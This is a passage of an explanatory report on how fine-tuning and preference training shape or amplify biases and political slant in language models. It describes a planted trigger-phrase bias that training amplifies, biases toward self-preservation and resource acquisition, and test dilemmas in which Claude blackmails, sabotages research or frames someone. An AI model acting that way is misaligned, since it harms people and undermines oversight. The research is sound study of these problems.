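The bias rate, measured on 500 prompts with and without the trigger phrase, rose from 0.194 to 1.00 under both DPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF. The bias had therefore spread to prompts that did not contain "can you". The formula predicts a result this extreme because the researchers set β to 0.001 for PPO, so even the 0.61-point gap between matched answers equals 610β.

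Best-of-N sampling raised the rate of biased answers from 20% with one draft to 60% with sixteen, well short of the ideal 97%. The 97% figure assumes that every prompt has the same 20% chance of producing a biased draft, but the bias was more common in the roughly one-fifth of prompts that contained the trigger. Using separate rates of 42.4% for prompts with the trigger and 11.8% for those without it lowers the prediction only to about 89%. The rest of the shortfall must come from prompts that almost never produced a biased draft, or from cases where the reward model scored an unbiased draft highest.

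A version of the experiment without the secret trigger phrase supports this explanation. Hahm and colleagues trained a model to give biased answers to any prompt about half the time, and best-of-16 raised its bias rate from 45.4% to 97.2%. This also shows that amplification does not require a trigger.

### What caused the amplification

In the most informative control, answers with and without "AI" were about equally good. The bias rate did not rise, and raters rejected the biased answer slightly more often than they chose it. When biased answers were only slightly better, best-of-16 still raised the rate from 11.0% to 33.2%. A pairwise comparison does not record how much better the winner was, so a slight but consistent advantage can skew many pairs.

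When two answers matched in content, all four public reward models tested usually preferred the version without "AI". Best-of-N sampling with these reward models still amplified the bias, because the language model's biased answers were better than its other ones. Testing on matched pairs seems the obvious way to audit a reward model, but it would not have revealed this problem in any of the four.

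Biased preference data can also affect a model that has no link between bias and quality. Hahm and colleagues trained two such models with PPO, using reward models built from the skewed pairs. The bias rate rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B, much smaller increases than in the original model. In another test, only 5% of the preference pairs favoured "AI" and the rest came from an ordinary dataset, but best-of-N still amplified the bias about as much as before.

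The researchers repeated the best-of-N experiment with nine more serious biases, and all nine became more frequent:

- **Propaganda:** the superiority of women over men, the moral superiority of ordinary people over elites, and military strength as the highest virtue.
- **Promotion:** Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike.
- **Goals for the AI itself:** staying in operation, acquiring resources and improving its own reasoning.

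The propaganda results are the most relevant to political slant. They suggest that raters who care about helpfulness and safety will accept some propaganda if the alternative is a much worse answer.

### The price of the attempted fixes

Hahm and colleagues tried three reward-modelling methods that other researchers had designed to stop models from exploiting flaws in a reward. They measured quality by win rate, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 chose the new model's answer over the starting model's, with each tie counting as half a win.

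| Method | How it works | Highest bias rate under PPO | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | discards information that does not help predict preferences | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| RRM | adds pairs with answers taken from other prompts, to break accidental links | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| WARM | averages several reward models | 1.00 | above 0.9 |

InfoRM and RRM limited the bias but lost most of the quality improvement. WARM kept the improvement but also all of the bias. Under best-of-N sampling, none of the three prevented amplification.

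Retraining the reward model on answers from the latest version of the language model had a similar drawback. Bias still rose quickly in the second and third rounds, and retraining did not suppress most of the increase until the fifth. By then, both answers contained "AI" in 64.52% of the pairs, so the reward model could no longer learn from those pairs to favour it. Quality also improved more slowly in that round.

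Detecting the problem was difficult too. The researchers looked for prompts where the model's answers fell into two clusters, one with higher rewards than the other. Their test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the biased model and only two for an ordinary one. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was "can you", which would have given an investigator a lead, but more than half of the flagged prompts did not contain the trigger.

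The experiment probably exaggerates how much answer quality must fall when a bias is removed. Hahm and colleagues had trained the model so that its good answers contained "AI" and its other answers were harmful. Any method that avoided the word had to favour worse answers. A typical model can write a good answer with or without a given slant, so removing the slant might lower quality only slightly.

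### How closely ordinary training resembles the experiment

Few datasets contain a link as strong as the planted one, and Hahm and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether alignment tampering emerges naturally. The results for slightly better answers and for 5% of pairs suggest that a much weaker link could be enough to amplify a bias. Hahm and colleagues also cite earlier work in which reward models trained to prefer truthful answers showed political bias. Truthfulness and political slant may therefore be linked in some real data, but that finding does not show that RLHF amplifies the slant.

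A similar word habit grew by accident in ChatGPT, which once offered a "Nerdy" personality. A reward signal used to train that personality favoured metaphors about creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes.

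According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the words even more than GPT-5.4. Because the reward favoured creature words directly, the case does not confirm that a link with quality is enough for training to amplify a bias. But it shows that a leading developer can miss an amplified habit for several model versions. Frequent mentions of goblins are conspicuous, and a slight political lean would be harder to notice.

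### When a majority crowds out a minority

A model can also become more one-sided when its reward model represents the raters perfectly. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer that supports more immigration and 40% prefer one that supports less. A model that reflected these raters would give the two answers in the same proportions. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that standard RLHF generally aims for a different result. When β is 1, the new share of each answer is proportional to:

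its share in the starting model × its share among the raters

If the starting model supports more immigration in 80% of its answers, the products are 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The new share is 0.48 ÷ 0.56, or 86%, which is further from the raters' 60% than the original 80%. A lower β increases the effect of the raters' majority preference. At β = 0.1, the same raters would push the model from 80% to 99.6%, and even a model that started at 50% would end at 98%.

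Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the model virtually ignores the minority's preference. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, a majority of 51% is enough to cause collapse, because the majority's answer has a slightly higher reward and a model that maximises reward always gives that answer. The penalty prevents this, but it also means that an answer the starting model never gives stays at zero, however many raters prefer it.

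Researchers disagree about the main cause. Xiao and colleagues blame the penalty, because it carries the starting model's imbalance into the result. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the cause is the goal of maximising average reward, and that the penalty only resists the collapse. Both effects appear in the formula, where the old probability preserves the starting imbalance and the exponential favours the highest-scoring answer. Adjusting β cannot remove both, since a high value preserves the starting imbalance and a low value lets the majority take over.

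Each paper therefore proposes a different objective. Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a bonus for variety, so that the ideal solution matches the raters' split. They apply the bonus only to answers that are reasonably likely under the starting model, because the pure version does not produce natural language. This restricted version reduced the mismatch between the language model and the reward model by 29% in Llama-2-7B and 41% in OPT-1.3B, compared with standard RLHF. The 2026 paper divides the reward for each outcome by its probability, so that common outcomes receive less reward.

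The experiments are weaker evidence than the theory that minority opinions are lost. Xiao and colleagues compared the probabilities of two complete answers and found that the starting model often gave one of them almost all the probability. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because a long answer is less probable than a short one regardless of content. The model could still express the minority's opinion in other words. Matching the raters is also a questionable goal when they are prejudiced. If 70% of them prefer an answer with a stereotype, a perfectly matched model will use the stereotype 70% of the time.

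### Stereotypes before and after alignment

Results from measuring real stereotypes are mixed. In an early comparison, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (*More RLHF, More Trust?*, 2024) asked four small models whether they agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements about 24 demographic groups. The models agreed with less than 40% of the statements before alignment and more than 80% afterwards. Most of the increase came from supervised fine-tuning, before preference training, so the result is poor evidence that preference training amplifies stereotypes. Li and colleagues suggest that the models had become more likely to agree with users in general. If so, they might also have agreed with flattering statements about the same groups.

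More recently, *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the version that Meta had aligned, and found that the aligned version showed less bias when asked openly but more on an indirect test. When asked whether black was related to things such as guilt or weapons, the base model gave biased responses 49.6% of the time and the aligned model 8.13%. In the indirect test, the models matched the words "black" and "white" with positive and negative words, where random matching would give a bias rate of 50%. The rate was 64.1% for the base model and 91.4% for the aligned model.

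Sun and colleagues looked for an explanation in the internal signals of a smaller Llama 3 model. After alignment, the model tended to process "black" and "white" as colours when the context was ambiguous, which may have kept its safeguards against racism from activating. When they altered these signals so that the words referred to race, biased matches fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. In the large aligned model, replacing the colour words with names associated with Black and white people reduced the rate to 38.5%.

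The indirect test may partly measure associations with the colour black. English often uses "black" for bad things that have nothing to do with race, and the aligned model gave almost the same result (93.6%) when the prompt specified colour. The comparison also covers everything Meta did after training the base model, so it cannot isolate the effect of preference training.

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, isolated the effect of preference training by applying the training themselves. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO and two other preference methods, mostly on a public Anthropic dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, and also trained Mistral 7B with DPO. To measure covert bias, they showed each model a tweet in African American English or Standard American English and had it complete a description of the speaker. They counted a trait as associated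 with African American English if it became more probable after tweets in that dialect. To measure overt bias, they named the racial group directly.

Before training, Llama 3 linked very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English and neutral ones with Standard American English. These covert associations stayed largely the same under all three methods, while overt associations changed more easily. Training for three times as long did not remove the covert pattern, and neither did switching to other preference datasets or translating 74,806 training examples into African American English. Supervised fine-tuning beforehand made the associations even harder to change. In one test, it reduced DPO's average shift from 0.175 to 0.053 on a logarithmic scale.

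The condition for amplification would predict this stability if the preference pairs contained little about dialect. Raters who compare answers for helpfulness seldom choose between two descriptions of a speaker, so training would create hardly any reward gap in either direction. The same reasoning explains why harmlessness training did not remove the bias.

Barnhart and colleagues trained only small models, and adjusted only a small set of added weights in each. Heavier training may have a larger effect. They also tested Meta's aligned version of Llama 3 8B, which had lost much of the original pattern but associated the vast majority of traits with Standard American English. They add that RLHF can amplify covert bias in some cases, so their results do not show that preference training is safe for stereotypes in general.

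## Which stage of training sets a model's values

In experiments by Barnhart and colleagues, covert associations with dialect survived three kinds of preference training, so they must have formed at an earlier stage. A model's positions on questions such as immigration seem to follow a similar pattern. Supervised fine-tuning usually has the most influence on them. The base model also has leanings that later training only partly removes, but preference training can overturn a position when the preferred and rejected responses in its data express very different values.

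### What the base model passes on

A reward model should reflect the preferences of the raters who compared the answers, whichever language model the developer built it from. Christian and colleagues tested whether this holds by using questions with one-word answers, such as what the greatest thing ever is. They had reward models score different words as answers to each question, then ranked the words by score.

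A single favourite word is weak evidence of a value, so the researchers used word lists that psychologists had compiled and checked. One list covers agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "family", "friendship"). The researchers compared the median rank of the agency words with that of the communion words in each of ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, using 27 wordings of a question about the best thing and 27 about the worst.

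When the question was about the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. When it was about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. A reward model that merely gave high scores to the word "love" would have ranked it highly both times, so the scores seem to depend on what the words mean.

The group averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d = 0.40–0.43). If the ranks followed a normal distribution, a random draw from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the two groups overlap a great deal. On average, the ten highest-scoring words for a Gemma model included five communion words and no agency words. Communion words also outnumbered agency words for the Llama models, by an average of 3.67 to 2.33.

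A second word list, about moral concerns, gave less consistent results. When asked for the best thing, Llama models favoured words about authority and fairness, and Gemma models favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity. But the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity were in the same direction when the models were asked for the worst thing, so they may reflect a tendency to choose certain words more than a value.

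Size could explain some of the difference between the Gemma and Llama models in the comparison of ten public models, because three of the four Gemma models had 27 billion weights and none of the Llama models had more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore also examined the language models from which developers build reward models. They measured the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, which are close in size, assigned to each word as an answer. The same split appeared in both the instruction-trained versions and the base models, so it existed before any alignment.

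They then compared the two models' whole vocabularies by running the formula for the ideal solution of preference training backwards. Any two models imply a reward that would turn one into the other, and the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities reveals it. This ratio can be huge for words that neither model would ever use, so the researchers weighted it by the average probability:

score = ½ × (p_Llama + p_Gemma) × log(p_Llama ÷ p_Gemma)

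If Llama answered "Freedom" 40% of the time and Gemma 10%, the word would score 0.25 × 1.39, or about 0.35. A word with probabilities of 0.004% and 0.001% would have the same ratio but score almost zero. In the real comparison, "Freedom" scored highest of more than 85,000 vocabulary items, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of different sizes, and the gap tended to grow with size.

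### How much preference data it takes to shrink the difference

Christian and colleagues tested whether preference data could remove the difference by training their own reward models from the two small models, using the same settings and data for both. One run used about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset. The gap between the Llama and Gemma versions was widest at the start and narrowed as each picked up some of the other's preferences. The Gemma version raised its scores for words such as "choice", and the Llama version raised its scores for "families" and "compromises". The gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training, before it had closed.

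Training runs on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset suggested that it takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the difference between the Llama and Gemma reward models. A reward model built on Qwen favoured communion more strongly than Gemma did, and its gap with the other two did not close even with that much data. A gap also remained between Llama and Gemma reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, though that group's method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities and may preserve its leanings too.

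Preference data can have a large effect on a value they address directly. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two public reward models, only one of which had trained on Anthropic's 160,800 pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. It used GPT-4 Turbo to label the features of each text and regression to estimate how many points each feature added to the score. The model without the Anthropic data scored harmless text 0.85 points lower than harmful text with otherwise similar features, while the model with the data scored it 2.09 points higher.

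Even so, the second model disagreed with the raters on 26% of the pairs it had trained on, including 8% where the first model had agreed with them. Some of these disagreements probably come from doubtful ratings. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the raters on 86% of the pairs where both reward models did, but on only 34% where neither did.

Raters who compare answers for helpfulness and harm rarely have to choose between freedom and love, which may be why the difference that reward models inherit from their base models lasts so long. Inherited leanings can affect a language model in two ways. The penalty in RLHF keeps the model near its own starting point, as Xiao and colleagues pointed out, and the reward model passes on the leanings of its base model. Christian and colleagues did not train a language model with their reward models, so the size of the second effect is unknown. A preference for "freedom"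 also does not clearly indicate a political position, since both left and right appeal to it.

### Supervised fine-tuning and the starting position

Bhatia and colleagues took up the next stage with base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. Their 550 questions came from PRISM, a collection of prompts by people in 75 countries. For each topic, they averaged the probabilities that an answer supported it, opposed it or stayed neutral. They then tracked these averages through training with two measures:

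drift magnitude = probability of a stance at the end of a stage − its probability at the start

drift time = steps until the stance comes close to its highest or lowest point ÷ all steps in the stage

A drift magnitude of 0.10 for support means that support became 10 percentage points more probable. A drift time of 0.10 means that the stance had nearly reached its extreme after a tenth of the training. Both measures depend on GPT-4o's labels, which seem reliable. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the labels by hand and agreed with 92%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o for 93% of 25,000 answers.

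Fine-tuning Llama-3-3B on WildChat raised its neutrality on immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of only 0.09. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca raised neutrality by 0.01 and support by 0.15. The choice between these two general-purpose datasets therefore determined whether the model shifted mainly towards neutrality or towards support.

Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the neutral examples in WildChat and found that 62% were refusals to answer, while 38% discussed the subject in a balanced way. WildChat's answers come from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which often declined to take positions, so training on them passes OpenAI's caution on to other developers' models. A model trained this way might avoid the subject when a user asks it to explain both sides of the immigration debate.

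Fine-tuning also seems to have the most influence in much larger models. For Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, researchers gave the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning (SFT). On tests of safety and alignment, these models scored much like the released versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The researchers had not expected this and warn that it may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini. Because the tests covered safety and alignment, they don't show whether Gemini's political positions also come from supervised fine-tuning.

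Even if fine-tuning data sets a model's values, removing the bad examples may not be an easy remedy. In a follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, Google DeepMind researchers report that filtering out examples with an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. The traits they studied included negative emotion, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test. A political slant could be just as hard to filter out, since the slanted economics answers that Graham and colleagues used had passed moderation checks.

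### Why ordinary preference data usually move values so little

Bhatia and colleagues continued training their fine-tuned models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with about 61,000 pairs from each. They used PPO, DPO and simple preference optimization (SimPO). They conclude that preference training caused little or no drift in the models' values, because the two responses in most pairs expressed similar values.

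When both answers in a pair take the same position, a change that makes the model favour that position raises the probability of both by about the same amount. This hardly lowers DPO's loss, so training does little to produce the change.

How strongly pairs with a value gap teach a position depends on how consistently one side wins. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward advantage of a position that wins a share w of such pairs is:

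advantage = log(w ÷ (1 − w))

If supportive and opposing answers each win half the time, the advantage is zero and the pairs cancel out. If one side wins 60% of the time, its advantage is 0.41, and at 95% it is 2.9. If one side always wins, no finite advantage minimizes the loss, so training keeps making the model more extreme until the developer stops it or the updates become negligible.

To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset in which one side always won. They took 9,453 prompts related to their topics from the two popular datasets and had a Qwen model write one answer for a position and one against it. One version of the dataset always marked the supportive answer as chosen, and the other always marked it as rejected. The table shows how much support for each topic changed during training on UltraFeedback and on the version that favoured support.

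| Topic | Data | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | UltraFeedback | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Abortion | wide value gap | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Immigration | UltraFeedback | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Immigration | wide value gap | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Climate action | UltraFeedback | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| Climate action | wide value gap | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |

The DPO results fit the explanation very well, but the PPO and SimPO results do not. PPO moved support more with UltraFeedback than with the artificial pairs on all three topics, and SimPO did so on immigration and climate action. The paper does not name the model behind the UltraFeedback figures, so the starting points may differ, but a rise of 0.27 is hard to call minimal when Alpaca added 0.15 to support for immigration.

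The extra support for immigration and climate action under PPO and SimPO came almost entirely from answers that had been neutral. One possible reason is that UltraFeedback rates answers for helpfulness and following instructions, and refusals score badly on both. Training a model to refuse less could reveal positions that its refusals had hidden, even if no pair in the data favoured one side of the debate. Bhatia and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is right, a small value gap is not enough to keep a model's positions stable.

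Their measurement of the gap also leaves out its direction. They calculated the distance between the stances of the two answers in each pair and found that most distances were small. The remaining pairs could favour both sides equally and cancel out, or they could all lean the same way. Hahm and colleagues found that best-of-N sampling amplified a habit even when only 5% of pairs favoured it. An audit of preference data should therefore count the pairs whose answers disagree and check which side those pairs favour.

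### How the training methods differed

DPO could also push the model in the opposite direction. When the artificial data favoured opposition to immigration, DPO raised opposition by 0.46 in a Llama-3-3B model that had been fine-tuned on WildChat. Bhatia and colleagues interpret the immigration results as evidence that DPO amplifies a model's existing lean but only partly shifts the model when the data favour the opposite view.

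Other topics don't fit this interpretation as well. On abortion, DPO raised support by 0.84 with one version of the data and opposition by 0.90 with the other, and both shifts came almost entirely from neutral answers. On the death penalty, opposition rose by 0.81 but support by only 0.30. A model that has learned to stay neutral may therefore be easy to push either way, so neutrality before preference training may not be a reliable safeguard.

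SimPO has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. It compares the two answers by their average log-probability per word fragment, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. It trains the model to favour the chosen answer by a fixed margin, and once the lead exceeds that margin, further training has less and less effect. Bhatia and colleagues use this to explain why SimPO usually moved positions less than DPO on the artificial data. However, changing the margin made little difference to the results.

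Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small shifts to its penalty for moving away from the starting model, and they found that a weaker penalty allowed larger shifts. Their penalty (β = 0.05) was 50 times stronger than the one Hahm and colleagues used, which helps explain why Hahm and colleagues saw a much larger shift under PPO.

DPO ran at 20 times the learning rate of PPO and SimPO, which makes any ranking of the methods uncertain because each DPO update could change the model much more. Bhatia and colleagues chose these rates because earlier work recommended them, but a comparison at matched rates might have narrowed the differences.

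PPO also moved values a great deal in models that had first trained on Alpaca. With the artificial data that favoured opposition, it raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 (DPO raised it by 0.26) and opposition to progressive economic and social policies by 0.54. The paper reports identical shifts for Llama and Qwen across all 11 topics, so at least one set is probably a copying error. If either set is correct, PPO does not reliably preserve the values a model learned in fine-tuning.

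### How far trained values carry to new situations

Bhatia and colleagues tested their models with direct questions on the same topics as the training pairs. Developers need values that also hold in situations they did not train for. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using fictional dilemmas in which Claude could reach a goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such an option 22% of the time.

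The researchers first fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the test. This reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with extra instructions that encouraged the AI to explain its ethical reasoning, and removed the instructions before training. The AI behaved the same way in both sets of transcripts, but training on the new set reduced the model's misbehaviour to about 3%. Nearly tripling the amount of data reduced it to about 1%.

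Training on close copies of a test can raise a model's score without improving its behaviour much elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like those in a blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Kutasov and colleagues therefore tried a dataset in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and Claude only gives advice. About 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of the test-like dilemmas, and the model trained on the advice also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

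The quality of the advice mattered more than that of the questions. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should behave. Without this rewriting, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, barely less than before training. The rewriting step works like a corrector, except that the revised answers go into the training data instead of to a user. It effectively instills whatever values the document contains.

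Anthropic can also intervene before the model learns to act as an assistant. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well before training it on ordinary chat transcripts. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning. This fits the evidence that early stages have a lasting influence, but the reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it put little pressure on the model's behaviour to change.

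Some of the values seem to depend on the name Claude. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of the dilemmas when the AI in the story had a different name. After training on the constitution, models also gave different answers about what Claude believes than about what they themselves believe, and this gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. A company that deploys a model under its own brand name may therefore get a model with somewhat different values from the ones the developer tested.

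Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives a less encouraging account from the same company seven months later. Lindsey reports that alignment training often fails to carry over to new situations, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues show that carefully written data can produce broad improvements on the tests they used, while Lindsey describes what often happens in practice. Lindsey also reports that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to tell from a model's answers whether it has adopted a value or only learned when to display it.

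Neither account covers political slant, where broad effects can be unwelcome. Blackmail is wrong in nearly every context, so developers want a model to apply that lesson as widely as possible. A political lean learned from answers about economics should not spread at all, but in the experiment by Graham and colleagues it spread to criminal justice and the environment. Developers cannot yet reliably predict which lessons will spread, so if they train a model to discuss immigration even-handedly in conversation, they still need to test whether it does so when it summarises the news or drafts a policy memo.

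## Whose preferences and principles the training data carry

A developer who wants no particular slant still has to choose raters, write their instructions and decide what to do when they disagree. If a model does the rating instead, someone has to write the principles it applies. Each of these decisions can give the trained model a slant that nobody intended.

The preferences in a training dataset may come from very few people. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, report that 115 raters made the 169,352 comparisons in Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. All the comparisons are in English. The dataset does not link them to individual raters, so researchers who train on it cannot check whose preferences a model has learned.

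### How raters' backgrounds affect their ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of raters' backgrounds in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025). They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and showed each person five chatbot answers to prompts about gender. Participants rated every answer on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity and openness, helpfulness, and stereotypical bias, producing 27,375 ratings. The answers came from a model without safety filters, which the researchers sometimes told to respond as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person.

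The table lists the statistically significant differences between groups.

| Raters | Compared with | Dimension | Odds of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | women | toxicity | 18% lower |
| Men | women | stereotypical bias | 21% lower |
| Conservatives | liberals | sensitivity and openness | 28% higher |
| Conservatives | liberals | emotional awareness | 27% higher |
| Black raters | White raters | sensitivity and openness | 58% higher |
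| Black raters | White raters | emotional awareness | 44% higher |
| Aged 51–60 | aged 18–30 | helpfulness | 41% lower |

The paper's summary presents these differences in odds as differences in ratings, which makes them sound larger than they are. If 30% of women agreed that an answer was toxic, 18% lower odds for men would mean that about 26% of men agreed. Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any dimension, but comparing two rich Western countries is a weak test of whether culture affects ratings.

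All participants first read the same definitions. Toxicity, for example, meant rudeness, disrespect, threats or attacks on particular groups. The participant groups still applied the definitions differently, and people within each group often disagreed too. Agreement about toxicity within the groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

Instructions can also change whose values a rating expresses. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) asked evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan which of two answers was more typical of their country's values. An evaluator who disliked those values should still have picked the typical answer. The same people might have chosen differently if asked which answer they preferred.

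Ali and colleagues then used DPO to fine-tune seven open models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness, on a scale from 0 to 1, than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Training on White raters' feedback produced emotional awareness scores 0.046 higher than training on Black raters' feedback, and training on women's feedback produced toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's. Training on one dimension had no significant effect on the other.

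Conservative and Black raters rated the answers higher for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. Raters who are easier to satisfy may approve answers that others would reject, and so teach the model a lower standard. The result also depends on GPT-4o-mini, which scored the trained models. If its scoring is closer to White liberals' view of emotional awareness, a model that had learned exactly what conservatives value would still score lower. Two human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 85% of 50 answers, but this does not rule out a shared bias.

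### Technical choices that outweigh demographics

How the researchers processed the ratings usually mattered more than who gave them. The table shows how much each version of the toxicity data reduced the models' toxicity, again on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rating scale | Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Five points | keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Three points | keep every rating | −0.225 |
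| Two points | keep every rating | −0.198 |
| Five points | average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Five points | majority vote | −0.158 |
| Five points | use one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Five points | keep only unanimous answers | −0.039 |

The choice of algorithm also had a large effect. When the models were trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to a prompt relative to one another, reduced it by only 0.020.

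Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping every rating worked 53% better than majority voting. Part of this advantage may come from having more data, since each answer had about three ratings and a majority vote reduces them to one. Keeping only unanimous ratings left even less data, because raters disagreed in about 85% of cases. But averaging also leaves one rating per answer, and it worked almost as well as keeping them all. Majority voting may have done badly because three raters with five options often pick three different ones. The researchers broke such ties at random, which would explain why majority voting performed much like using a single rater.

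These results concern toxicity, so they do not show that keeping every rating makes a model more representative. A model can become less toxic and still not reflect what a minority of raters wanted.

### What a majority label discards

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to the immigration question, and 60 prefer A while 40 prefer B. A developer who uses majority labels records only that A beats B. The label would be the same if 51 raters had preferred A, or all 100. A developer who keeps the split records 60 comparisons that A won and 40 that B won.

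When 60% of raters prefer A, a reward model trained on that split has the lowest average loss if it predicts 60%. Raising the prediction to 99% would increase the loss from 0.67 to 1.85. If the model were trained on the majority label instead, the same change would reduce the loss from 0.51 to 0.01.

The difference carries over to a language model that starts by giving A and B equally often:

| | Majority label | Split kept |
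|---|---|---|
| Best prediction of A's support | 100% | 60% |
| Reward advantage of A | grows until training stops | 0.41 |
| Share of A in the ideal solution, β = 1 | approaches 100% | 60% |
| Share of A in the ideal solution, β = 0.1 | approaches 100% | 98% |

Keeping the split in the preference data helps only if later training preserves it. Xiao and colleagues showed that a low β suppresses minority preferences even when the data include them.

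The split also doesn't show who the 40 raters are. If a different 40 are outvoted each time, each rater is in the majority on most questions. If the same 40 are outvoted on every question, perhaps because they are more religious than the rest, the majority labels never reflect their preferences. Nobody can tell these cases apart unless the dataset records who gave each rating.

Research on content moderation suggests that some groups are repeatedly outvoted. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that most demographic groups had rules for spotting unsafe material that the majority had labelled safe. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), models trained on majority labels became overconfident about posts on the boundary between hateful and merely offensive. The researchers suspect that reward models have the same problem but have not tested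 them.

However, some disagreement is error. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* acknowledges that in a 2–1 split, one rater may have misread the post. Ali and colleagues removed about a quarter of the people they first recruited, for reasons such as failing attention checks or finishing too quickly. Keeping every rating means keeping the careless ones that such checks miss. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) reviews methods that model the disagreement directly, for example by predicting the proportion of raters who would choose each label, or how a particular demographic group would divide.

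### Preferences that raters cannot express

Raters can choose only among the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model drafting the answers never produces a religious reply, even a perfectly representative group of raters cannot choose it. This could be one reason Bhatia and colleagues found small value gaps in popular preference data.

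Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers that differed on one of several value dimensions. The analysis used two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey: one from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 leading models answered the same everyday prompts in English, almost all their average scores were on the secular and self-expressive side, in a range that covered only 41% of people's preference scores.

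Drawing several answers from the same model added little variety. On average, a set of four included a traditional answer 15% of the time and a security-minded one 30% of the time. Asking a model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

The researchers then tried to train two Llama models towards each of the four kinds of values. With ordinary sets of answers, fine-tuning barely worked, even when the answers came from 21 different models. With the deliberately varied sets, the fine-tuned models beat the originals in roughly 70–90% of comparisons. GPT-4o chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the experiment tests what models can learn from the data, not what people want. The results suggest that recruiting more diverse raters will achieve little unless the answers they compare are diverse too.

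### Reach across countries

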